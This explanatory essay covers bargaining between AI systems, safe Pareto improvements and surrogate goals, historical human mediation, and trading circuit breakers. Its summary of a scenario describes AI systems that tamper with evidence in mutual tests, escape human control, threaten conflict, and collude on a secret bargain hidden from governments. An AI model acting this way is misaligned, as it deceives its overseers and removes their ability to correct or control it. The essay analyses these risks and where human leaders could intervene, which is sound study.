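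One reader objected that a clash need not mean all-out war. In the reader's scheme, each side demands 51 per cent and destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which it falls short of its own demand. Each side ends up with 47 per cent, so the clash destroys only 6 per cent of the total. But the loss grows quickly with the demands, and if both sides demanded 60 per cent under the same rule, each would end up with 20 per cent. The scheme also requires a punishment that can be applied in small amounts, which is possible with computing power or money but not with a nuclear strike.

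### Making a failed negotiation less costly

Even if nobody can rescue a failed negotiation, people can arrange beforehand for failure to do less damage. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how the sides negotiate so that each does at least as well as it would have without the change, however the original negotiation would have turned out.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, Alice or Bob, whose judgment it trusts. By default, each representative raises an army and then either demands the desert or gives way. If both demand it, the countries go to war and each loses 3 units of payoff.

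Before the representatives start, the two governments can agree to give them different instructions. The representatives may not raise an army, and each can only send a leader to demand the desert or stay away. If both leaders demand it, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the representatives must treat that result as if it were as bad as the war, for example because their pay depends on it.

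| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs by default | What the representatives play for after the change | Countries' payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash no longer destroys anything. If each would have demanded the desert one time in four, war would have broken out one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know those odds to see that the change can't hurt them.

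A mediator would have more trouble getting both sides to accept a fixed split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each side may expect the other to give way. If Aliceland expects a payoff of 2, it will reject a compromise worth 1, and Bobbesia may reason the same way. Both can accept the new instructions, because whichever side would have won the desert still wins it.

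Neither country can safely disarm alone. If Bobbesia sends no army while Aliceland sends one, Aliceland gets 5 and Bobbesia loses 5. Each government must therefore make its instruction conditional on the other's, as in a program equilibrium, and be able to check the other's instruction. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding case, in which the sides can check a commitment only afterwards. Ordinary inspectors would be better suited to this than to reading an AI's code, but a check after a surprise attack would come too late.

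The arrangement also depends on Alice and Bob fearing a harmless clash as much as a war. If they don't, they will demand the desert more often. Clifton describes a way to give an AI such a fear, called a surrogate goal. In the example, an opponent who carries out a threat makes its target lose 10 and loses 2 itself. The target's AI adopts an extra goal that its principal doesn't care about, such as preserving a worthless file, and treats an attack on it as equally bad. If the opponent would lose only 1.9 by attacking the file, it will threaten the file instead. The AI gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, the principal loses nothing of value. The opponent has to believe that the AI has this goal, and Clifton lists convincing the opponent as an unsolved problem.

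Even if the representatives behave as planned, their principals might not. A government that knows a clash will be harmless may appoint a tougher representative, much as an insured driver may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects each side to join only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, but it has not settled how to test for that. If several safe improvements are available, the sides may also disagree about which to adopt.

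The improvement may also leave a serious risk in place. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of the game of chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. Their scheme cuts the expected loss to 2 by replacing the crash with a lottery, which still ends in a crash five times in twelve. If the drivers can commit to destroying things of value, they could instead both swerve, which is worth 3 to each, and then each destroy something worth 5. Each driver would still lose 2, but there would be no crash. The second method is clearly better for governments facing a nuclear war, provided they have something suitable to give up. Outsiders can also help by buying a contract whose payout depends on how the negotiation turns out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that with such buyers a safe improvement exists in nearly every game, except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

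In a related method called renegotiation, AI systems keep their original demands but look for an outcome better for both sides if those demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that do this. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of one AI that demands 50 per cent and another that demands 80 per cent and would set off a doomsday device if refused. Renegotiation could leave them in a much smaller conflict, in which both try to seize power without the device.

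All these methods give people their main role before the crisis, when principals choose the instructions and exchange proof of them. People can also undermine the methods at that stage, for example by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that a war might kill everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, so it suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach its supervisors. The drawback is that the AI would have to judge for itself whether they were out of reach. It would be safer for people to approve or refuse particular surrogate goals in peacetime.

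### Why developers might have to coordinate first

AIs may become far better negotiators than people, but Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that skill and good intentions aren't enough for them to solve these problems on their own. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to one in the Cuban missile crisis. Torges thinks that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding war.

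Even intelligent negotiators can fail to agree if they follow different rules about what counts as an acceptable deal. One may seek the largest total gain and the other the most equal shares, and each may refuse anything else to avoid being exploited. They may also start from different assumptions about whether a threat is a bluff. Each rule favours somebody, so they would have to bargain over which one to use, and that negotiation can fail in the same way.

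Torges draws a parallel with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. If upbringing can produce such differences between people, separate training might produce them between AI systems. Systems with shared origins might differ less, for instance when Chinese researchers train defence systems with American models. But Torges notes that even identical training procedures can produce incompatible systems, because training starts from random values.

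Developers don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour them, but they know that a catastrophic war would hurt everyone, so they have less to disagree about. Their later systems may lack the advantage of this ignorance. Developers could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one joint system. Torges prefers the joint system because it removes the need for AIs to bargain, but expects developers to find compatible features easier to arrange.

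Ignorance becomes less of an advantage as the race goes on. A company that believes it is ahead will want the others to adapt to its system. In Torges's simple model, a follower adapts if it can see what a clear leader has chosen. Coordination is least certain in a close race, because each company may commit to a choice before seeing the other's, as with the two 60 per cent demands.

A neutral body could help at this stage. Torges suggests holding tournaments between different laboratories' systems and testing each new system against existing ones in isolation. If two systems fail to reach a deal in a test, their developers can still change them. Torges warns that testing new systems against existing ones might make the race worse, because the first system released would set the standard for the rest.

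Human oversight doesn't remove the problem either. Clifton doubts that overseers would systematically use rational bargaining strategies, and notes that people often reject unfair offers even when accepting would leave them better off. Clifton suggests that a manual for overseers, an idea from another researcher, Saunders, could include advice on bargaining in a crisis. Clifton also asks when people come to believe an AI's threats and promises. The agenda discusses limiting contact between people and AI delegates, since an opponent's AI might threaten what the overseer values most. Such limits would make it harder for a human mediator to talk to the system making the decisions. Clifton poses most of these as research questions, and the agenda doesn't test how well human mediators would perform.

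### Three AIs divide the universe

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a story that shows how these pieces might fit together. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group. In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, dominates the race, and in one ending it shuts down its best system, Agent-4, after learning that Agent-4 has its own goals. The new version starts again from January 2027. Its two main changes are that OpenBrain has close competitors and that Agent-4 resists.

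The US president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, to test each other for hidden goals. The Department of Energy presides, but the AIs design and run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 can't be trusted, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can't settle the matter. They judge Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the president reasonably orders a shutdown without waiting for certainty. The shutdown doesn't end the danger, because Agent-4 has already escaped human control and allied with Deep-2, the leading Chinese system.

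Several governments then adopt Agent-4, and it and Deep-2 gain influence over many countries' weapons. After an Iranian attack on a data centre, the US retaliates but avoids further escalation, partly on Elara-3's advice. Agent-4 and Deep-2 approach Elara-3 directly and threaten a devastating conflict unless it agrees to a deal. The three agree to divide space, with Deep-2 getting 50 per cent, Agent-4 getting 25, and Elara-3 managing the remaining 25 for the US and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 get more than they could expect to win by fighting, but Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything.

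Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about an accompanying arms control treaty. To enforce both agreements, the three AIs design another system, Consensus-1, which will eventually run on most of the world's AI chips. Most governments believe that it enforces only the treaty. China's leaders learn too late that Deep-2 has betrayed them. No human mediates between the AIs at any point, and most of the people who inspect data centres don't know about the bargain they are enforcing.

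The story is more useful as a thought experiment than as a forecast, although its author, a researcher named Steven, says he considers its events the most likely course. If a story had ten steps and each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story would come true only about one time in nine. Several steps in this story seem less likely than that. AI has to improve very quickly, one company has to succeed in making its system honest while another fails, and the three AIs have to build a secret bargain into Consensus-1 without human experts finding it. Steven says he is more optimistic than his colleagues about making AI trustworthy. He also thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model.

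Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He suggested that the US might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed, though he added that similar things often happen in the group's crisis exercises. One reader thought the story gave the public and the US government too much credit, and expected people to soon forget the hospital deaths that prompt officials to act. Another reader wanted separate versions for real companies, since each might behave differently if it were in the lead.

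The secret deal between the AIs may be the most questionable step. Steven tried other endings before borrowing Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and he doesn't know whether he kept returning to it because of something true about the world or because of "a lack of imagination". The three AIs also agree on a division very easily, although Torges's argument suggests that separately developed systems might disagree about what is acceptable.

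### Where human leaders could have leverage

Human leaders have the most power in the story while they control the hardware. For the first few months of the treaty, they shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and cut high-speed connections between the remaining chips. Inspectors from several countries work on site. The new chips take nearly a year to make, which gives leaders far longer to decide than the seven minutes in the missile timeline. Once Consensus-1 runs on most chips, people have handed enforcement to a system that the AIs designed. Leaders who wanted better terms would have to insist on them before then.

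Hardware control works only if people can find the hardware. In the scenario, intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared computing below 5 per cent of the total, and the inspections depend on tools that people invested in beforehand. An earlier American inspection scheme looks for traces of Agent-4 in foreign data centres, but the AI Futures Project considers that method's reliability highly uncertain. Inspections also have to cover the AI's design, because checking that a data centre trains no new AI wouldn't reveal what Consensus-1 is designed to do. To find out, people would need their own copy of its instructions and training records, and experts who can interpret them without relying on any of the three AIs. The same precaution might have helped in the mutual tests, where Agent-4 had access to the evidence against it.

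Ratification could add another check. AI negotiators could propose terms, but a deal would take effect only after a legislature or similar body had approved its full text. In the story, governments sign the treaty in December and it takes effect at the new year, which leaves little time for scrutiny. A longer process wouldn't by itself expose a secret agreement, but it would help more if the law allowed the enforcement system to carry out only the published terms and if independent engineers built and tested that system. Leaders might still feel forced to approve a deal if the AIs could start a war during the delay, so they would need to keep weapons out of the AIs' control during deliberations.

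The White House also has leverage that it doesn't use. It knows about the whole bargain from Elara-3, so it could warn Beijing that Deep-2 is hiding something. But China's leaders would have good reason to doubt an American warning not to trust their best AI, just as Galtieri doubted Haig's envoy. A third country that China trusted, with its own experts and its own access to Consensus-1, might have persuaded them.

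## How human intermediaries have performed in international crises

The fictional crisis had no outsider whom China trusted. Governments in real crises have often found a trusted outsider, and those cases, in which every party was human, give some idea of how much such people achieve and how long they need.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but for the next six days they had no quick way to reach each other.

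During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev went through embassies, whose staff had to translate, encrypt and cable them. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a letter suggesting that Soviet weapons could leave Cuba if the US promised not to invade, and the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it. Before Kennedy replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, in which Khrushchev also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had hardened his terms or was losing control of the government. The Soviet embassy's messages to Moscow were no faster. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoir *In Confidence* (1995) that a Western Union messenger collected the embassy's coded telegrams by bicycle, and the diplomats could only hope he went straight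 to the office.

The president's brother Robert, who was attorney general, used Dobrynin as a private channel. Neither man was strictly an intermediary, because each worked for one side. Khrushchev had already used an earlier contact of Robert Kennedy's, the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov, to pass on false assurances about the weapons going to Cuba. Moscow had told neither Bolshakov nor Dobrynin about the missiles, and both seem to have repeated in good faith what they had heard. As in the worked example of A and B, the messengers' honesty did not stop the sender from lying.

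The channel was more useful on the evening of 27 October, when Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The president did not want to make this concession publicly because it would have looked like betraying an ally under threat. When Dobrynin later brought a letter recording the arrangement, Robert Kennedy handed it back.

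The next morning, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, again over Radio Moscow to save time. The secret offer may not have changed his mind. An aide, Oleg Troyanovsky, remembered Dobrynin's report arriving during the meeting where Soviet leaders settled their answer, and by then Khrushchev was already inclined to accept Kennedy's public terms. The report probably added urgency, since Robert Kennedy had asked for a reply within a day.

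U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, was the main outside intermediary in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 24 October he asked Khrushchev to suspend arms shipments, and Kennedy to suspend the blockade, for two to three weeks. Khrushchev agreed but Kennedy did not, because work on the missile sites could have continued during the pause. U Thant then made a narrower request, which both accepted, that Soviet ships briefly stay away from the blockade line and the US Navy try to avoid confronting them. The Americans had quietly suggested this second appeal because Khrushchev could give way to the United Nations more easily than to the US Navy. Dorn and Pauk argue in *Unsung Mediator* (2009) that historians have underrated U Thant's contribution. He made it easier to keep the ships apart, though Khrushchev had ordered several Soviet ships to turn back before either appeal.

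Kennedy also had a fallback plan involving U Thant. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that a former UN official in New York had held a draft proposal to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. On a signal from Washington, the official would have passed it to U Thant, who would have announced it as his own idea. Kennedy could then have accepted the same terms as a UN proposal rather than a Soviet demand.

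U Thant had less success getting the settlement verified. Khrushchev had agreed that UN inspectors could confirm the removal of the missiles, but Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit them when U Thant flew to Havana on 30 October. The Americans had to photograph the missiles on the decks of departing ships instead.

Another intermediary, the Soviet intelligence officer Aleksandr Feklisov, may have had no authority to negotiate. He discussed a possible settlement with the American television reporter John Scali, and officials in Washington took the terms for an offer from Khrushchev. The historians Fursenko and Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found no sign that Moscow had authorised the proposal. The mistake did no damage because the terms resembled those in Khrushchev's first letter. If they had been more generous than Khrushchev would accept, Kennedy might have waited for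 a deal he could not get.

Because of these delays, both governments set up a direct link, the "hotline", which opened on 30 August 1963. It carried text by teleprinter because a written message leaves less room for misunderstanding than a phone call and gives the reader time to think. The hotline cut delivery from hours to minutes, but leaders could still lie over it, so it works best when neither side gains by lying. For example, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. The hotline became the model for the channels governments now propose for AI incidents.

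### What hundreds of crises show about mediation

A single crisis can't show whether mediation usually helps, because nobody knows how it would have ended without the mediator. Political scientists therefore compare many crises using data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since the end of the First World War. The project counts an episode as a crisis if leaders see a threat to basic values, believe they have limited time to respond, and think fighting has become more likely. Leaders can have days or months to respond, so most of these crises allowed far more time than a missile warning would.

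Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, analysed more than 400 crises from this dataset. Outsiders had mediated in about three in ten. The researchers sorted the mediators by the most forceful thing they did. Facilitators passed on information and kept the sides talking, formulators also proposed terms, and manipulators used their own rewards or threats to push the sides toward a deal.

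Mediated crises were more likely to end in a formal agreement, and manipulation was the mediation style with the strongest effect. Facilitation did the most to reduce tension between the two sides in the following years. A mediator who wants both results therefore needs a mixture of styles. Many real enemies have no direct contact, so the success of facilitators does not necessarily contradict Fey and Ramsay's theorem.

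*Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley 2008) followed pairs of states after their crises and found that mediated settlements tended to be less stable in the long run, especially when the mediator had used leverage. Beardsley argues that a mediator's money or threats make peace attractive only while they last. Once the mediator turns to other matters, each side compares the deal with what it could now win by fighting, and may want new terms. The sides may also have learned less about each other's strength than they would have by bargaining without a mediator.

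All these comparisons face a selection problem, because mediators don't enter crises at random. Suppose there are 100 easy crises, of which 60 per cent would end in agreement without help, and 100 hard ones, of which 20 per cent would. Mediation raises both rates by 10 percentage points. If mediators take on 80 hard crises and 20 easy ones, 38 per cent of the mediated crises end in agreement and 52 per cent of the others do. Mediation then looks harmful even though it made agreement more likely in both groups.

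The bias can also make mediators look more effective than they are, since leaders often accept a mediator only when they are ready to settle. If mediators have no effect but handle 80 of the easy crises and 20 of the hard ones, they will seem to raise the rate of agreement from 28 to 52 per cent. Researchers can compare crises with similar levels of violence, but a leader's private readiness to settle doesn't appear in any dataset.

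Selection could also explain part of the fragility, because settlements of hard disputes are more likely to break down whoever arranges them. But it doesn't easily explain Beardsley's finding that mediation improves the prospects for peace at first and worsens them later, since those settlements should be fragile from the start.

An experiment can avoid the selection problem. Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, had groups of students negotiate a simulated border crisis modelled on one between Ecuador and Peru, some with a mediator and some without. The groups with a mediator reached agreement more often, and a manipulative mediator helped more than a facilitator. This supports the finding about agreements, but the students had no armies or voters, and the experiment can't show whether a settlement would last.

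### Pakistan and Qatar between Washington and Tehran

The mediation in the 2026 war, during which the false report about the Chinese ship circulated, is unusually well documented. The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Oman and Qatar had mediated between the US and Iran before, but Iran was now firing at Gulf states that hosted American forces.

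Pakistan took their place. It borders Iran and had cultivated President Donald Trump for a year. According to Kurlantzick's *How Pakistan Became the Iran War’s Unlikely Peace Negotiator*, its steps included nominating Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize and partnering with a cryptocurrency firm he co-founded. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, had lunch at the White House in June 2025 and could reach Trump directly during the war.

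Munir and Trump discussed the war by phone on 22 March, and Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif spoke to Iran's president the next day, according to DW's *US-Iran deal* (2026). Sharif then offered to host talks in Islamabad. A week later Pakistan and China published a five-point plan, but the fighting got worse, and Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait.

On 6 April both governments received a two-stage proposal through Islamabad. *How we got here* (2026), an account in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes it as an immediate ceasefire and a reopening of the strait, followed by 15 to 20 days of talks on everything else. Munir spent the night on the phone with the American vice president, JD Vance, the American envoy Steve Witkoff and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi.

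Neither side wanted to move first. On 7 April Sharif publicly asked Trump to extend the deadline by two weeks and asked Iran to reopen the strait for the same period. Less than two hours before the deadline, Trump agreed to suspend the bombing if Iran reopened the strait, and Iran agreed to reopen it if the bombing stopped. These promises were much like the conditional programs that disarm only if the other side does, except that Pakistan had to relay them between the two sides. The truce came 16 days after Munir's call with Trump.

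Iran and Gulf states reported new attacks within hours of the ceasefire, and the United States and Iran described its terms very differently, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026). Nevertheless, 300 American and 70 Iranian delegates came to Islamabad on 11 April for the first public, face-to-face negotiations between the two countries since 1979. They met for 21 hours in three rounds, into the next day, and left without a deal. In an interview with Georgetown University in Qatar, *How Pakistan brought Iran and the United States to the table*, Pakistan's ambassador to Qatar, Muhammad Aamer, denied that the talks had failed and said Pakistan had never expected to settle everything in one sitting. As a representative of the mediator, he had obvious reasons to take that view, but the two sides did keep communicating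 afterwards.

Trump extended the truce indefinitely at Pakistan's request later that month, although the second round of talks Pakistan had hoped for did not take place, according to The Journal's *Pakistan forges ahead with diplomatic efforts to bring Iran and US together* (2026). An American blockade of Iranian ports became one of the sharpest disputes. By mid-May the talks had been stuck for about ten days, and both sides asked Qatar to help. It agreed on condition that the ceasefire held and nobody attacked Qatar.

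The Qatari team made five discreet trips to Tehran to work through gaps in the Pakistani drafts. On 19 May it flew from Tehran to Washington and edited the text inside the White House while calling Iranian officials, according to Aaj News' *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* (2026).

The arrangement nearly collapsed in June. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the final ten days from interviews with officials in *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal*. On 7 June, while a Pakistani minister was in Tehran with a message urging Iran's supreme leader to accept the deal, Israel struck Beirut. Iran fired missiles at Israel, and then the US and Iran began striking each other. By 11 June, a plane carrying the Qatari mediators could not leave the runway in Tehran, and Trump was threatening to hit Iran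 "VERY HARD TONIGHT". Qatar's emir called Trump, told him the deal was close and asked him to wait, and Trump cancelled the strikes.

The Qataris returned to Tehran for another 17 hours of negotiation. On 14 June, when a deal was close, Israel struck Beirut again, which Iran had described as a red line. The mediators argued that retaliation would only help the deal's opponents, and Iran held back. Munir passed messages between the sides through the night in Pakistan before Sharif announced the agreement. Trump and Iran's president signed it on 17 June.

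In the memorandum, the US and Iran declared an end to the fighting, reopened the strait and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement, when the US blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Mediators had helped arrange a "de-confliction cell", a contact group meant to enforce the ceasefire (Gulf News, *Iran, US agree roadmap to final deal within 60 days*, 22 June 2026), but it did not prevent nearly two weeks of American bombardment and Iranian counterattacks in July.

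The mediators have been trying to restore the June deal ever since. In October Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said that Tehran had offered through Islamabad to reopen the strait if the US lifted its blockade, and that Trump had refused, according to ABC News' *Iran remains open to talks with US under Pakistan-brokered deal, envoy says* (2026). The standoff was still going on in late November, when Euronews published *Iran vows 'every means' to counter US blockade after Trump threat* (2026). These events fit Beardsley's pattern of quick agreements that don't last, but one case can't confirm it, and this dispute was extremely hard to resolve.

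### What the mediators supplied and what they could not speed up

The mediators' scarcest resource was access. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had been in deep hiding since the war began, and few outsiders could get a message to him. Egypt's intelligence chief opened a line to the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, who was in touch with Khamenei. Pakistan relayed messages through a secure system, and Ahmed and colleagues report that its staff could get life in prison for leaks.

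The mediators needed each government to trust them only enough to take their drafts and reports seriously. They did not create trust between the two governments, and one source close to the talks said they had never seen a process with less of it. Pakistan's friendships helped it earn the trust it needed. Munir was close to Trump, and the analyst Michael Kugelman told DW that China's public support for the Pakistani effort mattered to Iran, which depends on Chinese trade. This division of labour fits fairly well with Kydd's argument that two sides with secrets may need two friendly envoys. However, nobody outside the talks knows which assurances either government believed.

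Drafting mattered because the sides could respond to someone else's text without first making an offer. Iran wanted to postpone any discussion of its enriched uranium, but the mediators persuaded it to commit to diluting the stockpile in return for American promises on oil sales and frozen assets. Iran had also demanded at least $500 billion in reparations but settled for $300 billion in pledged investments, which were tied to a final deal and had no clear source of funding. In early June, Qatar gave Iran its own financial assurances, which made Qatar a manipulator in Beardsley's sense.

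The mediators also gave leaders a way to back down. Under the April plan, both sides could commit at the same moment through Pakistan, without appearing to negotiate with each other. Trump, who had threatened the death of "a whole civilisation", later said he wouldn't really have been in favour of the ceasefire, but "we did it as a favor to Pakistan". The remark may have been true or just polite, but either way he had found a reason to stop that didn't involve Iran.

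Much of this evidence comes from the mediators or from anonymous officials, and the White House declined to comment on the reconstructions. Both governments also had their own strong reasons to want a pause by April. The mediators may therefore deserve more credit for making it possible to stop that night than for the decision to stop.

Intermediaries had little control over speed. In 1962 communications equipment caused much of the delay, but in 2026 the mediators had secure links and could phone either capital. Iran's answers still took days, because its officials passed messages through many hands to keep them secret and because American attacks had fragmented its leadership. This improved after a representative of Khamenei came to Islamabad. Washington's position, by contrast, could change between one call and the next. Diplomats also spent 45 minutes on whether a clause should contain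 "etc." or "including", more than six times as long as an American president would have to decide on a response to incoming missiles.

The mediators were usually waiting for Iranian negotiators to get permission to agree, because Iran's leaders were scattered and afraid of surveillance. Better software might have shortened the translation and drafting, but it could not have given that permission. The attacks that had helped the US win quickly on the battlefield also made it harder to find someone who could accept its terms.

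The mediators also could not control Israel, which was outside their talks. Israeli strikes on Lebanon interrupted the process on 7 and 14 June, and later delayed the follow-up talks in Switzerland by two days. Pakistan's position has also become more complicated. The Jerusalem Post's *Pakistan military 'cautiously optimistic' on Iran-US mediation* reports that Pakistan signed a mutual defence pact with Saudi Arabia and Turkey on 7 August, and that Saudi Arabia is fighting the Iranian-backed Houthis in Yemen. Pakistan says the pact is defensive, but Tehran may now wonder whose side Pakistan would take in a wider war.

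### Why it mattered that leaders could order a halt

When these mediators succeeded, they persuaded a leader who could then give an order. On 11 June the emir needed to convince one man, who could cancel the strikes the same day. *U.S. and Iran edge toward talks as Hormuz shipping hits three-week low* (Magdy and Becatoros, 2026) reports that Iran halted its attacks in late July after the Americans paused theirs, even though the two governments were not negotiating directly.

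Human forces don't always wait for orders either. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb any missile battery that did this. The mistake didn't lead to an American strike because the strike also needed a person's approval, and Kennedy chose to wait. Khrushchev's acceptance of Kennedy's proposal arrived the next morning.

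Most of this experience still applies if AI systems only advise the two governments, but it applies less well if AI agents can launch attacks themselves, even if they obey every order to stop. Pakistan sometimes waited days for an Iranian reply during a war in which AI-assisted targeting had helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in a day. Agents on both sides could do enormous damage during such a wait, so the mediator would need a pause in attacks before negotiations began, rather than as their first result.

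No precedent exists for mediating with an AI system that no leader can call back. Trump could grant a favour to a friend, and Khrushchev could lose less face by yielding to the United Nations than to the United States. An AI system might have no friends and no fear of humiliation. It might still respond to evidence or a better offer, but the mediator would first have to learn its goals.

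## Cases in which automated systems acted faster than people could supervise them

People may be too slow to order the pause in attacks that a mediator would need. Stock exchanges faced a milder version of this problem years ago and introduced automatic trading pauses. Grid operators, missile-warning officers and air-defence crews have also worked with machines that act within seconds. Investigators have reconstructed several failures in these settings in detail.

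### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs the day. To protect itself against falling prices, an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

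According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This works well if heavy trading means that many buyers are available, but high-speed trading programs can also raise the volume by reselling contracts to one another. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-speed programs buy those 900 and resell them to one another until volume reaches 20,000, the program then sells 1,800, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.

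| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 | High-speed traders, who had been buying, begin to sell heavily, and the E-Mini falls 3 per cent in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic pause stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
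| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their normal prices |

People could see that prices were falling but not why, and some of their information was late. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes starting at 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late, or even later. A trader watching those quotes could have missed the whole burst of high-speed trading before the pause.

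Each firm could still switch off its own programs, and many did. Although this was sensible for each firm, it hurt the market because the programs stopped buying as well as selling. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below normal.

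The pause ended the fall in the E-Mini without stopping the original seller, whose program kept selling until about 2:51 while the price rose. Five seconds without trading gave buyers time to return. The pause worked even though nobody knew what had caused the fall, and people still dispute the cause. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found no single culprit and noted that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year.

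### Why a circuit breaker needs authority over everyone

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts an automated system when a set limit is crossed, so that people can catch up. People have to choose in advance what to measure, where to set the limit, how long the halt lasts and how activity restarts. The E-Mini's breaker stopped all trading in the contract before carrying out waiting orders that would have pushed the price outside a set range.

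The exchange could do this because all E-Mini trading ran through its own computers. Trading in individual shares was harder to control. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were falling sharply, but other exchanges carried on, so orders could go there instead. After the crash, regulators required all American exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

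No one has the authority to make two hostile armed forces stop firing at the same time. Suppose navies A and B agree to program their drones to stop firing for ten minutes whenever either side loses 20 drones in a minute. If A's drones stop and B's don't, B can attack freely for ten minutes. B might even sacrifice 20 cheap drones to trigger A's pause. An outside body could enforce the rule only if both navies gave it a way to stop their drones, and each would worry that the other might steal or imitate the stop signal.

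A shorter pause would be easier to accept. A's drones could stop for five seconds and stay stopped only if B's had stopped too, so A would risk stopping alone for five seconds instead of ten minutes. This is the same kind of conditional promise as in the disarmament game, except that each side can check the other's behaviour without reading its code. The two navies would still need to agree on what counts as stopping.

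A known limit can also make people act sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused its stock markets after a 5 per cent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices closer to the limit, and regulators dropped the scheme within a week. A commander who expects a compulsory pause has a similar reason to attack just before it.

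### The Iberian blackout of 2025

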